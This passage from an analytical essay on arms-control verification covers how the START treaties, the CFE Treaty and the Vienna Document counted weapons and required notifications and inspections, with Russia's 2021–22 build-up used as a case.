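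At least nine-tenths of that fall came from the change of rule. Pifer estimates that the United States actually had about 2,200 warheads deployed in July 2009. A cut from there to 1,800 would have removed 400 warheads, only a tenth of the fall. The real reduction was probably smaller. Collina's *U.S. Reveals Nuclear Force Plan, Arsenal Levels* reports that the State Department counted 1,968 "operationally deployed" warheads at the end of 2009. In *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, Kristensen estimated about 1,950 for early 2011 on much the same basis, including the weapons stored at bomber bases.

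A breakdown by weapon shows where the other warheads went. The U.S. State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* gives this breakdown for January 2009, when the American total was 5,576. The public New START sheet had only six numbers in total for the two countries, so the missile loads for 2011 are Kristensen's estimates, which leave the last column four short of the declared total.

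| United States | Launchers or bombers, START I, January 2009 | Warheads, START I | Launchers or bombers, New START, February 2011 | Warheads, New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 550 | 1,250 | 450 | about 500 |
| Submarine missiles | 432 | 3,264 | 288 | about 1,152 |
| Heavy bombers | 216 | 1,062 | 144 | 144 |
| **Total** | **1,198** | **5,576** | **882** | **1,800** |

Submarines account for about 2,112 warheads, more than half of the difference. Of these, 576 belonged to 96 tubes that START I still counted as carrying six warheads each, the same number of tubes as on the four Trident submarines that the United States had converted to carry conventional cruise missiles. Another 384 belonged to 48 tubes on the two submarines that are normally in dry dock without missiles. The remaining 1,152 came from the 288 missiles that were at sea or ready to go there, which START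 I counted as carrying eight warheads each but which carried about four.

Before New START, 94 B-52 bombers alone counted as 940 warheads, or ten each. New START counted every bomber as one warhead. Kristensen estimated that more than half of the 144 bombers in the new total had no nuclear mission but still had some equipment that made them countable.

The U.S. warhead count rose from 5,576 in January 2009 to more than 5,900 in July, apparently without any new weapons. The United States appears to have moved 50 empty silos from the Minuteman III column, where each missile counted as at most three warheads, to the column for the Peacekeeper, a retired missile that counted as ten. That would add at least 350 warheads to the total.

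American disarmament was real, but START I still counted most of the warheads that the United States had taken off its missiles over many years. *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), a Pentagon fact sheet, put the whole stockpile at 5,113 warheads in September 2009. That figure included short-range weapons and warheads in reserve, but not the roughly 4,500 that the United States had retired and not yet dismantled. The START I count of deployed long-range American warheads was therefore larger than the entire American stockpile.

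Russia's count fell from almost 3,900 to 1,537. Most of the fall came from the counting rule, but the split between the rule and disarmament is less certain here because the number of warheads Russia actually deployed is known only from outside estimates. In March 2010, Kristensen estimated that Russia deployed about 2,600 warheads and that the New START rule would count about 1,740. The figure Russia declared 11 months later was about 200 lower. Russia was retiring old missiles at the time, so the difference may be partly real reductions and partly error in the estimate.

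Comparing limits is just as misleading, because New START's ceiling of 1,550 and START I's ceiling of 6,000 count different things. The White House described the newer ceiling as 74 per cent lower, which is arithmetically correct. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* repeats the comparison, though it calls the older limit "START-accountable".

The START I figure was more useful to a planner who arms against the worst case, because it was closer to the number of warheads a rival could deploy in a crisis. In February 2011, the United States had 450 land-based missiles and 288 submarine missiles. With a full load of three warheads on each land-based missile and eight on each submarine missile, they would have carried 3,654 warheads, more than twice what they were carrying. New START gave Moscow a better description of American forces at the time, but a worse indication of how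 many warheads those forces could carry. It partly made up for this by also limiting and listing launchers.

### Where the uncounted weapons go

A state near a treaty limit has good reason to keep its forces where the treaty does not count them. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 capped each side at 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, but it had no verification provisions and left the United States to define which warheads counted as deployed. The United States counted bomber weapons on aircraft or in storage at bomber bases. Over the next several years, according to Kristensen, it moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from those bases to central storage sites, where they no longer counted. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* notes that the U.S. count also omitted warheads that could go on systems in overhaul or on systems with conventional missions.

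New START ended the incentive to move bomber weapons and introduced a different one. It counts each bomber as one warhead, so a base with 22 B-52s counts as 22 warheads whether its bunkers are empty or hold hundreds. Each bomber weapon that does not count leaves room under the ceiling for a warhead on a missile, which can reach its target in far less time. Kristensen calculated that the new rule would leave out about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads if applied to the forces of early 2010. Collina found it surprising that the Pentagon planned to keep up to 60 nuclear bombers, the least significant part of the force, and suggested that the counting rule may have been one factor. His suggestion is an inference about motive, but the rule certainly favoured bombers.

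Both START treaties left out warheads in storage and short-range nuclear weapons. Leaving out stored warheads favoured the United States. In 2011 it had some 2,290 strategic warheads in reserve, by Kristensen's estimate, and plenty of room for more warheads on its missiles, while Russia had loaded its missiles nearly to capacity. Pifer presents this reserve as a hedge that would let the United States go above 3,000 deployed warheads within months if Russia cheated. A Russian planner could reasonably see it as a threat. Leaving out short-range weapons favoured Russia, which had between 3,700 and 5,400 short-range warheads, against about 760 for the United States.

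The largest gap in the CFE Treaty's count was geographical. The area of application stopped at the Urals, so a tank moved east of them by train was no longer counted and could be brought back the same way. The Soviet Union had moved large stocks east before it signed. The area also excluded south-eastern Turkey. Equipment stored inside the area still counted. Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, of which no more than 16,500 could be in active units, and the rest had to stay at designated sites.

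The treaty exempted weapons that were still being manufactured, held in museums, used only for research, awaiting export or disposal, or crossing the area within seven days. The exemption for internal security forces covered only armoured combat vehicles and multi-purpose attack helicopters, so a police force's tanks and howitzers still counted.

States could also have used these exemptions to hide weapons, so the negotiators treated exempt equipment much as they had treated look-alikes. States had to list exempt equipment at declared sites in their data, with a label such as "security", "export" or "research". If a state reported an unusually high number of exempt weapons in more than two successive annual exchanges, the other parties could require it to explain why in the treaty's consultative commission. A government could still build up a reserve of armoured vehicles in its interior ministry,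 but it would have to either report them to its neighbours or lie about them.

The data exchanges under the nuclear treaties had no column for warheads in storage. The United States voluntarily published its stockpile total in May 2010. When reporters asked whether Russia would follow, a foreign ministry spokesman replied that once New START was in force, Moscow could consider disclosing its deployed strategic delivery systems and their warheads, which the treaty already counted.

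## Keeping the declared figures current

Agreed counting rules make two states' figures comparable for a single date. After that date, the figures become less accurate as factories deliver new missiles, crews remove old ones from silos for repair, and armies move tanks between brigades. The parties to the CFE and START treaties started with a full list, replaced it at fixed intervals, and reported changes in between.

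### Exchange calendars

Under both START treaties, the declared figures followed a six-month cycle that started on the first day of the month after entry into force. START I entered into force on 5 December 1994, so its figures describe forces in January and July, while New START's figures describe forces in March and September. The New START parties had 45 days from entry into force, until 22 March 2011, to exchange their first database.

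Updates every six months were too infrequent for some purposes. In 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that their governments would also exchange quarterly statements of their current strategic forces and the weapons they planned to retire. According to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012), these statements supplemented START I for fifteen years.

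CFE parties exchanged full lists only once a year, on 15 December. The lists described forces as of the following 1 January, so each party had to include any transfers it planned for the last two weeks of the year. Under the *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, parties also reported how many weapons had entered or left service in the past 12 months, and how many had moved into or out of the treaty's area. A neighbour could use these numbers to check the new total. Suppose a state declared 1,000 tanks last January and has since put 40 new ones into service, retired 100 and sent 60 east of the Urals. It should now declare 880. If it declares 950, at least one of its figures is wrong. It must also give the last reported locations of the 60 tanks that left the area, so the neighbour knows which units should have shrunk.

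Between the December exchanges, the 10 per cent threshold for reporting a change in holdings applied to each unit separately. A regiment with 31 tanks reached it when its holdings changed by four tanks, and a squadron with ten attack helicopters when its holdings changed by one. Changes were measured from the last annual exchange, so a regiment that lost one tank a month would reach the threshold in the fourth month. But a state could move 300 of its 3,100 tanks, by taking three from each of 100 such regiments, without having to report a change in any unit's holdings, and its neighbours might not find out until the next December.

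The START treaties had no such threshold. START I required a party to report each change in its data within five days, even if the change concerned a single missile, unless another notification had already covered it. New START also required a report of each change.

### The life of one missile

If a party reports that a missile has left a depot and that a missile has arrived at a base, the recipient needs a unique identifier to tell whether they are the same missile. START I required identifiers in change notifications only for missiles on mobile launchers, but New START extended them to all missiles and heavy bombers. When the treaty was signed, the State Department (2010) explained that each identifier would appear in the relevant notifications and that inspectors could check it. The State Department listed only missiles and bombers, although the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote that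 launchers would have identifiers too. A silo hardly needs one, because it does not move and can be identified by its designation and coordinates.

A New START annex published by the U.S. Department of Defense sets out 42 numbered notification formats. The table uses them to track a hypothetical Russian missile, number 417, which is solid-fueled and silo-based.

| What happens to missile 417 | Notification | What Russia reports |
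|---|---|---|
| It leaves the plant | Format 9, 48 hours ahead | Type, identifier, plant and date of exit |
| It reaches a depot | Format 3 | 417 is at the depot, non-deployed |
| A crew loads it into a silo | Format 3 | The depot has one missile fewer, and 417 is deployed in a named silo |
| A crew takes it out for repair | Format 3 | The silo has no missile, and 417 is non-deployed at the repair site |
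| Russia launches it in a test | Format 15 beforehand, Format 3 afterwards | Planned date, launch area and impact area, then the removal of 417 from the data |
| Or Russia destroys it | Format 24 in the annual plan, then Formats 21, 22 and 23 | The number of missiles due for elimination that year, then the intent to destroy 417, the start of the work and its completion |

The 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant was meant to let the United States watch by satellite and compare what came out with what Russia had reported. Under START I, American inspectors had continuously monitored the factory at Votkinsk, where Russia built its mobile missiles. The Bush administration agreed to end this monitoring, and Russia refused to restore it under New START. Format 9 covers only solid-fuelled missiles, so the notice did not apply to Russia's liquid-fuelled ones.

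A Format 3 message can contain several changes, so one message can record both the depot's loss and the silo's gain. For each change, the sender gives the difference and the new total. Format 15, the launch notice, has no space for a unique identifier, so the United States would know from it that a launch was coming but would need the later change notification to know that Russia had used missile 417.

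Each message also has a reference number. In "RNC/SOA 12-0147/9", RNC stands for Russia, SOA stands for the treaty, and the rest means message 147 of 2012, in Format 9. When missile 417 reaches the depot, Russia cites this number in the new message, so an American analyst can trace the missile back to the plant. The recipient can also tell that a message is missing if 147 and 149 arrive without 148.

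### How the centres handle a message

Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who promoted the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the early 1980s, wanted them to do more than pass on notifications. Their working group imagined centres where the two sides could also discuss nuclear doctrine and stay in close contact during an incident of nuclear terrorism. The agreement of September 1987 gave the centres a narrower role. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports that the American delegation had proposed various roles and the Soviet delegation had insisted on keeping to nuclear matters, though some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one in the Ministry of Defence. They began formal operations on 1 April 1988.

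The State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes the American routine. An agency drafts a notification and sends it to the centre, usually electronically. Watch officers proofread it and check that its format is right and that it complies with the treaty. Other staff review it, and the centre then transmits it by the deadline that the treaty or the drafting agency has set. The Americans always write in English and leave the translation to the recipient.

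When a Russian message arrives, a watch officer translates it and distributes it to the agencies that need it. The officer deals with the most urgent messages first and may telephone the military and intelligence agencies before the written version is ready. An officer who knows Russian must always be on duty. The fixed formats make translation easier and let a computer do some of it, because only the entries differ from one Format 9 message to the next.

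None of the 42 formats simply acknowledges receipt, but a recipient who finds a message unclear sends Format 41 to identify the doubtful entries and say what needs explaining. The other side answers with Format 42, which it can also use to correct its own mistakes. Staff at the two centres test the line every two hours by contacting each other. Time magazine reported in 2023 that the American centre had two back-up sites and that its lines to Russia used both satellites and undersea cables.

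These tests make a missing message more informative because they help rule out a broken line. If the line worked at ten o'clock and again at noon, the recipient can be fairly sure that equipment failure does not explain a message missing between those times.

The centres can also send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001 the attack on the Pentagon cut the building's link to the Russian military just as American forces were going on high alert. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite this as evidence that the centres can prevent a misunderstanding. Gottemoeller had an interest in the matter, as she had been the chief American negotiator of New START, and she and Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence that the centres are the reason accidental escalation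 has not occurred. The episode does at least show that a link kept open for routine messages was available in an emergency.

European notifications under CFE and the Vienna Document instead go through a network that links most OSCE states. The American centre has operated the United States' end of this network since November 1991.

### Five or six messages a day

In 1988 the two centres exchanged 1,800 messages, almost all of them about the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. New START produced a similar flow for twelve years. The Arms Control Association's *New START Hits 1,000 Notifications* reports that the parties had passed 1,000 notifications by 4 August 2011, six months after the treaty entered into force. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) put the total at over 2,300 by mid-May 2012. By early 2019 it had reached 17,516, according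 to the Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty*.

The last American count of notifications sent by both countries was 25,449 on 1 February 2023, four weeks before Russia stopped sending them. The Russian news agency TASS gave 25,311 for the same date, but it may simply have used an older count. Both figures give an average of just under six notifications a day.

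Some of these messages dealt with inspections and exhibitions of weapons rather than changes in weapons. Thirteen of the 42 formats are for this purpose, covering details such as flight plans and lists of inspectors. But these messages were probably a small share of the total. Inspections stopped in March 2020, yet the average number of messages a day was only about a tenth lower between early 2019 and February 2023 than in the previous seven years.

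### Why a running record is harder to falsify

A state that reports only an annual total can hide a missile by lowering that total by one. Under New START, hiding one would have taken much more. Suppose Russia had claimed to have destroyed missile 417 but kept it in a shed. It would first have had to send false notices that the work had started and finished, giving a place and dates that American satellite images might contradict. It would then have had to omit 417 from every later database and running total. If inspectors ever found a missile with that number at a base, they could prove from Russia's own messages that something was wrong. Officials could repaint it as number 305, but they would then have to keep inspectors from ever seeing both missiles numbered 305.

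Suppose each false message has a 3 per cent chance of being exposed. One false annual total then carries a 3 per cent risk, whereas 20 false messages carry a combined risk of about 46 per cent if the chances are independent. They probably are not, because one good cover story may serve for all 20, so the real risk for 20 messages would be between 3 and 46 per cent.

Cross-checking the messages in a running record can expose careless mistakes and clumsy lies, but it is much less useful for detecting a missile that was never recorded. If Russia had secretly built a missile and never given it a number, no message would have contradicted any other. Only an outside observation, such as a satellite image of an unannounced shipment from the plant, could have revealed it.

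The record also helps two honest states interpret small changes. Between September 2018 and March 2019, Russia's total of deployed missiles and bombers rose by seven, while the American total fell by three. The Federation of American Scientists attributed both changes to normal maintenance and upgrades. Outsiders had to rely on judgement because the public figures were only totals, but American officials could look up which missiles had gone into which launchers and where they had been before. This is what the State Department meant by calling the data base and its notifications a "living document". The notifications would have helped less in explaining why Russia's warhead count had risen by 41, because Format 3 has no space for the number of warheads on a missile.

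### Costs and common errors

Someone has to be on duty at all hours to receive the messages. Staffing a single desk for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, and the American centre needs technicians as well as watch officers. The bases and depots probably bear the larger burden, because their staff have to record each movement and report it in time. The State Department expected New START to be simpler and less costly to carry out than START I, but it gave no figure for either treaty.

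The published totals do not separate corrections from new reports, so they don't show how often the parties made mistakes. The rules do show which mistakes the negotiators expected. New START has a general format for corrections, another for complaining that a telemetry recording is incomplete or of poor quality, and a third for explaining what went wrong. When a CFE party corrected its first figures within the 90 days allowed, the new figures counted as the original ones, so a government could admit a clerical error without admitting that it had signed a false declaration.

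A CFE party with thousands of units to list could easily leave one out, so it had to number its objects of verification in sequence, with the last number equal to the declared total. If a state declares 400 objects but its list ends at 399, the recipient can see that something is missing. Numbering does not reveal a unit listed in the wrong place. A battalion within 15 kilometres of its regiment's headquarters could share the regiment's entry, but one 16 kilometres away was separately located and needed its own. If a clerk listed the more distant battalion under the regiment, inspectors might find 31 fewer tanks there than the state had declared.

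Late reports are harder to judge because the recipient may already have seen the change by satellite. Suppose a satellite photographs a crew removing a missile from a silo that the data base lists as full. Under START I's five-day rule, the recipient had no reason to question the mismatch on the second day, since the report might still be on its way. If no report had arrived by the sixth day, the recipient had reason to ask for an explanation, even if an officer had only forgotten to file the form.

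## Giving notice of exercises and missile launches

States give notice of exercises to explain why a brigade has moved to a neighbour's border and when it will leave. Declared holdings show where the brigade is based, but don't include this information.

A military exercise looks much like the first stage of an attack. In both, troops leave their barracks, draw fuel and ammunition, and assemble under a commander. During the Cold War, European states feared that one alliance would use large manoeuvres as cover for a surprise attack. According to the OSCE, they wanted early warning more than geographical limits on forces.

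Advance notice helps because it describes what a harmless exercise should look like. If a state has announced that 12,000 troops will exercise at one training ground from 3 to 12 September, its neighbours have reason to ask questions if they see 30,000 troops there, or if the 12,000 are still there in October.

### Forty-two days and 9,000 troops

The Helsinki Final Act asked for 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. The present rules, in the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011 on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2011), require at least 42 days' notice and apply to much smaller exercises. The notice gives the purpose of the exercise, its dates and area, the command in charge and the forces taking part. Above a second set of levels, the state must also invite the other participating states to send observers. The Arms Control Association lists both sets:

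| Forces engaged | Notice required from | Observers required from |
|---|---|---|
| Troops, including support troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 mm or more | 250 | 250 |

An exercise has to reach only one of these levels, so one with 500 armoured combat vehicles requires both notice and observers even if it has only 8,000 troops. The levels are lower for amphibious landings, helicopter landings and parachute assaults, which require notice at 3,000 troops and observers at 3,500. Neighbours should already know about most large exercises from the calendar each state submits the previous November.

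There is an exception for exercises that commanders call without warning their own troops, because an army cannot test how fast a division can leave its barracks if it publishes the date six weeks ahead. The state gives notice of such an exercise when the troops start, and it need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

Chapter III of the document lets a state question another about "unusual military activities". The worried state sends a written request for an explanation, and the other state has 48 hours to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the first state can request a meeting, to be held within 48 hours and open to other interested states. Either side can then call a meeting of all participating states, again within 48 hours. At that meeting, the OSCE's Permanent Council and its Forum for Security Co-operation jointly assess the situation and may recommend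 ways to calm it, but they cannot order anyone to withdraw troops.

The sequence takes about six days if everyone uses all the time allowed. That is quick for diplomacy, but a 72-hour snap exercise could end a day before the deadline for the first meeting.

### Staying under the threshold

The thresholds apply to a "single activity" under a "single operational command", and only the state where the activity takes place has to announce it. These rules suit one army training in one country. Graef (2025) points out in *From crisis to strategy* that many exercises now cross borders, and the part in each state often falls below the thresholds. Suppose Russia and Belarus train 24,000 troops together, with 8,000 in Belarus and two groups of 8,000 in Russia under separate headquarters. If each group counts as its own activity, neither government has to announce anything, even though a neighbour would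 face all 24,000 troops.

In September 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for Zapad-2017, a joint exercise near Poland and the Baltic states. That was 300 short of the level that would have required them to invite observers. Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, put the number at more than 100,000. Many other Western estimates were lower than hers but still several times the declared figure. The estimates could differ this much without anyone miscounting soldiers, because Russian forces were holding other drills in the same weeks and the total depends on which of them counted as part of Zapad. A government can decide that in advance when it writes the orders.

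A state that calls an exercise a snap inspection does not have to give the 42 days of warning, however large the exercise is. On 26 February 2014 Russia ordered a surprise check of forces in its western and central military districts, involving about 150,000 troops by its defence minister's count. The next day, armed men without insignia seized Crimea's parliament. Governments trying to understand events in Crimea also had to work out whether the much larger force on the mainland was about to move.

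An exercise below the threshold is weak evidence of bad faith, though. Graef notes that European armies shrank after the Cold War and turned to expeditions abroad, so few of their exercises were large enough to require notice. Since 2005, most notifications have been voluntary or have followed a 2012 decision about smaller exercises. Graef reads this decision as requiring a state with no notifiable exercises to announce one smaller exercise, while the Arms Control Association describes it as encouraging states to do so. States have repeatedly proposed lower thresholds but have never reached the necessary consensus. NATO also benefits from the rule that counts each host country's part of a multinational exercise separately.

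### The requests of 2021 and 2022

In the spring of 2021, Russia massed troops near Ukraine and in Crimea, which it had annexed in 2014. Ukraine used the Chapter III procedure in April, but Russia did not attend the consultations. Russia then announced the troops were going home. Ukraine's delegation later said the troops had left equipment near the border, according to the record of the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council and the Forum* (2022). Several states tried the procedure again in December, as the build-up resumed.

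In February 2022 two sets of requests ran side by side:

| February 2022 | Request to Belarus | Request to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Lithuania asks about a joint exercise with Russia, on behalf of the three Baltic states | |
| 11 | | Ukraine asks about forces near its border and in Crimea |
| 13–14 | Belarus attends consultations on the 14th; Russia stays away | The 48 hours run out, and Russia replies late |
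| 15 or 16 | | 44 states attend consultations; Russia stays away |
| 16 | Belarus attends the meeting of all states; Russia stays away | |
| 18 | | Russia stays away from the meeting of all states |

(Canada dated the consultations on Russia's forces to the 15th, and Ukraine to the 16th.)

According to Interfax-Ukraine, Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, had asked Russia for the details a proper notice would have contained: the aims of the activity, its exact location and end date, which formations were taking part and what equipment they had. Russia's letter arrived a few hours after the deadline. Suspilne reported that Ukraine's foreign ministry refused to treat it as a reply because it was late and did not answer the questions.

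Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said Russia was not conducting any significant activity that required notice, so Chapter III did not apply and Russia would not attend (Interfax, *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*). The Russian delegation said the exercises were scheduled and called the request groundless (TASS, *Ukraine’s request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless*). According to a Russian account carried by Embassy Life, Moscow's reply pointed to Ukrainian forces near Donbas and accused Kyiv of diverting attention from them.

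Zakharova's answer applied the wrong test, because Chapter III sets no minimum number of troops. As quoted by the Kyiv Post, it covers militarily significant "unusual and unscheduled" activities outside normal peacetime locations. The delegation's claim that the exercises were scheduled was more relevant, but a scheduled exercise above the thresholds requires 42 days' notice, and Canada's delegation said Russia had given none.

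Ukraine estimated that Russia had more than 1,800 tanks and 4,800 armoured combat vehicles nearby, about seven and ten times the respective levels that require notice. Russia could reconcile its two claims only by treating this force as many separate exercises, each below the thresholds.

Belarus was more forthcoming. It attended both meetings about its exercise with Russia, "Union Resolve 2022", and said the activities on its territory were below the thresholds, which implied fewer than 9,000 troops. Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary general, had said on 3 February that he expected 30,000 Russian combat troops in Belarus.

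The record of the OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council and the Forum* (2022) shows how Lithuania challenged the Belarusian claim. On 21 January the general in charge of Belarus's combat training had said publicly that almost all the country's armed forces would take part, together with Russian units. Belarus had also written that some Russian units on its territory were performing tasks outside the exercise, and Estonia's delegate mentioned border protection as one such task. Under the single-activity rule, Belarus could leave troops out of the exercise total by giving them a different task.

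Belarus invited Lithuania and Latvia to send observers for the last three days of the exercise, from 18 to 20 February. Lithuania welcomed the offer but objected to replacing agreed measures with voluntary ones. A state that chooses whom to invite and when can show observers an orderly final phase and keep them from seeing the rest. Lithuania had announced two exercises of its own for that year and was preparing to host two Belarusian officers as observers in March.

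On 20 February, when the exercise was due to end, Belarus's defence minister announced that the two countries would continue inspecting their forces. Four days later Russia invaded Ukraine, and some of its troops advanced towards Kyiv from Belarus.

### What the procedure revealed

Russia never supplied troop numbers. Other governments presented their own, based on satellites and intelligence. At the meeting on 18 February, Ukraine estimated that Russia had between 126,500 and 150,000 troops near the Ukrainian border and in Crimea, and Canada said that Russia had more than 150,000. The U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *U.S. Statement for the Vienna Document Joint PC-FSC Chapter III Meeting* (2022) put the total at 169,000 to 190,000, up from about 100,000 on 30 January.

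The governments' figures differed partly because the American one also included internal security units and Russian-led forces in eastern Ukraine. A Russian declaration in the Vienna Document's format would have given the other states an official figure to check against what they could see.

The procedure did show that Russia would not explain itself, even with 44 states present. But Russia had also refused in April 2021 and had not invaded then. A refusal is a weaker warning when the state has refused before without attacking, just as a missed report is a weaker warning when the government is careless about reporting. In February 2022, the size of the force and the speed of its growth were stronger evidence than the refusal.

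Canada's delegate complained that Russia regularly inspected other countries under the Vienna Document while doing as little as possible when its own forces were involved. Russia could do this with few consequences because the document is only politically binding. Its neighbours could record a complaint or withhold their own information in return, which would have hurt them too.

Only a full and truthful reply from Moscow could have reassured its neighbours, but such a reply would have disclosed an invasion plan. This was, in Zagorski's terms, an intended war, and questions about an exercise could not prevent it. The procedure also gave little warning beyond the intelligence that several governments were already publishing. Graef found in 2025 that no state had invoked it since March 2022.

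### Telling the other side about a missile launch

A radar crew that detects a ballistic missile has minutes to decide whether it is part of an attack. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine close to the coast can arrive much sooner. A procedure with a 48-hour deadline would be too slow, so the launching country has to explain the launch beforehand.

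In Moscow on 31 May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of every planned ICBM or SLBM launch at least 24 hours ahead, through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area, and the coordinates of the area where the warheads should land. It remains valid for four days from the planned date, so a short delay does not require another notice.

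For a launch from a submarine, the notifying country only has to name a body of water or a quarter of an ocean. This tells a radar crew where a test might come from, but is far too vague to help anyone find the submarine. Giving warning without exposing one's forces is much harder for armies, because a useful notice of a land exercise has to give the troops' location fairly precisely.

A launch notice is also a poor cover for an attack. A large exercise may need the same troops and tanks as an invasion, so a state can explain away a real build-up by falsely announcing an exercise. Russia's neighbours in early 2022 had to judge what an army might do next. A radar crew can compare the number and direction of missiles with a launch notice almost at once, and 200 missiles heading for North America would not match a notice of one test flight from northern Russia to Kamchatka, on Russia's Pacific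 coast.

A launch notice has to reach the people watching the radar. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway's Arctic coast to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the Russian radar crews, who saw something that resembled a missile fired from a submarine. The alarm reached President Yeltsin before the rocket's course showed that it was no threat. Analysts still disagree about how dangerous the incident was. The 1988 agreement did not cover the launch, but a notice sent under it could have been lost inside the receiving government in the same way.

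In 2023 Russia committed to keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement, and the United States did the same. That agreement has no end date, and a party must give 12 months' written notice to leave it, so the duty to notify did not end when New START expired on 5 February 2026.

That day Igor Korotchenko, the editor of a Russian defence magazine, called for the exchange to continue (TASS, *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*, 2026). He argued that prior notice lets early-warning crews track a test without mistaking it for an attack. But he described the notices as a New START practice, although the 1988 duty predates that treaty by 22 years. He also treated their continuation as a choice the two governments still had to make.

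It is harder to establish whether they have sent a notice before every launch in 2026, because the two centres exchange these messages privately. An outsider who sees a test in the news cannot tell from the launch alone whether the other side had received notice.

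## Checking the figures while protecting secrets

Detail makes a declaration believable only if the other side can check it. A national total of 500 missiles is hard to disprove, but if the declaration names a silo, an inspector can go there and count the warheads on the missile inside.

Satellites can check some of the declared details without anyone's permission, such as the number of silos and whether a submarine is in port. New START forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide weapons from them, although the State Department noted that the ban did not apply to existing covering practices at ICBM bases or to weather shelters. Satellites cannot see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so the two sides also needed inspectors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) quotes testimony from General Kevin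 Chilton, who commanded American strategic forces, warning that without the treaty the United States would have no right to inspect Russian strategic forces.

### Inspecting one missile

New START allowed each side ten Type One inspections a year, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight Type Two inspections, at sites with only non-deployed weapons. In a Type One inspection of a missile base, inspectors counted the warheads on one missile. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out most of the procedure.

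Suppose American inspectors want to check a Russian silo base. They give at least 32 hours' notice but don't name the base until they have landed. Russia then has one hour to restrict activity there. Until the inspectors have chosen a silo, nobody may take a missile away, drive out a closed vehicle large enough to hold one, open a closed silo or start work on the warheads.

The Russians take the inspection team to the base and tell it how many warheads each missile there carries. The team leader then picks a silo, so Russia has committed to a figure for every missile before it learns which one the inspectors will see.

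At the silo, the inspectors use a satellite-navigation receiver to confirm that they are in the right place. The receiver belongs to Russia, so the inspectors have already tested it at two known points and sealed it in its case for the journey. If Russia gave the silo's coordinates to the nearest second, the reading must match them to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude (12 seconds of latitude is about 370 metres).

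The inspectors watch from within 50 metres as the crew opens the silo. The crew may remove the front section, the part of the missile that holds the warheads, and drive it to a building for viewing. In that case, each inspector may look into the silo for up to three minutes to check that the whole section was removed, and the inspectors may follow the vehicle. They search the building for other warheads, then watch or seal the exits while the crew prepares the front section out of their sight.

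The crew may put a cover over each warhead. Inspectors can look at the covers beforehand and measure the hard ones, which makes it difficult to hide two warheads under one cover. Each inspector then has up to 15 minutes to view the front section from no more than five metres away. If Russia declared four warheads, the inspectors should see four covered warheads. Afterwards they check the building again, in case the crew removed a warhead while preparing the section.

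A missile may also carry objects that are not warheads, such as decoys. Russia has to satisfy the inspectors that these are not nuclear, and it may use a neutron detector, which counts neutrons but gives no picture of what is inside the object. The Russian escorts take two readings of the background radiation, average them, and add four times the square root of the average. If the background is 100 counts, the threshold is 140, and an object that reads 140 or less passes. The square root is about the size of a typical random fluctuation, so chance will almost never make a harmless object fail.

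Nobody tests the covered reentry vehicles for radiation. New START counts each one as a warhead, so if Russia put an empty one on a missile, it would only use up part of its own allowance.

### How many inspections

The two European agreements set most of their quotas according to the number of units or sites a state reports:

| | New START | CFE Treaty, after the reductions of 1992–95 | Vienna Document |
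|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspections a state must accept each year** | 10 Type One and 8 Type Two | 15 per cent of its objects of verification | 3 inspections, and 1 evaluation visit for every 60 units it reports, up to 15 visits |
| **Where inspectors go** | Declared bases and facilities | Declared sites, and other areas by "challenge" | An area chosen by the inspecting state, or a reported unit |
| **What they check** | Warheads, missiles, launchers and bombers | Weapons in the five limited categories | Military activity in the area, or the data on the unit |

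A CFE party with 400 objects of verification had to accept 60 inspections a year. Challenge inspections, which had a separate, smaller quota, let a team search up to 65 square kilometres even if the host had declared nothing there, but the host could refuse. The Vienna Document's three inspections go to whichever states ask first, so a state that becomes worried about its neighbour in autumn may find that others have used them all.

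START I allowed 28 inspections a year at about 70 sites, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, while New START allowed 18 at 35 Russian sites. Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said this came to almost twice as many inspections per site. He was right only if each Type One inspection counts as two because it combined checs that START I had split between separate visits. The number of allowed visits per site rose by less than a third, from 0.40 to 0.51 a year.

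Inspections became more informative under New START. Inspectors under START I confirmed only that a missile carried no more warheads than the counting rule attributed to it, while those under New START checked the number declared for that particular missile.

### The chance of finding a false site

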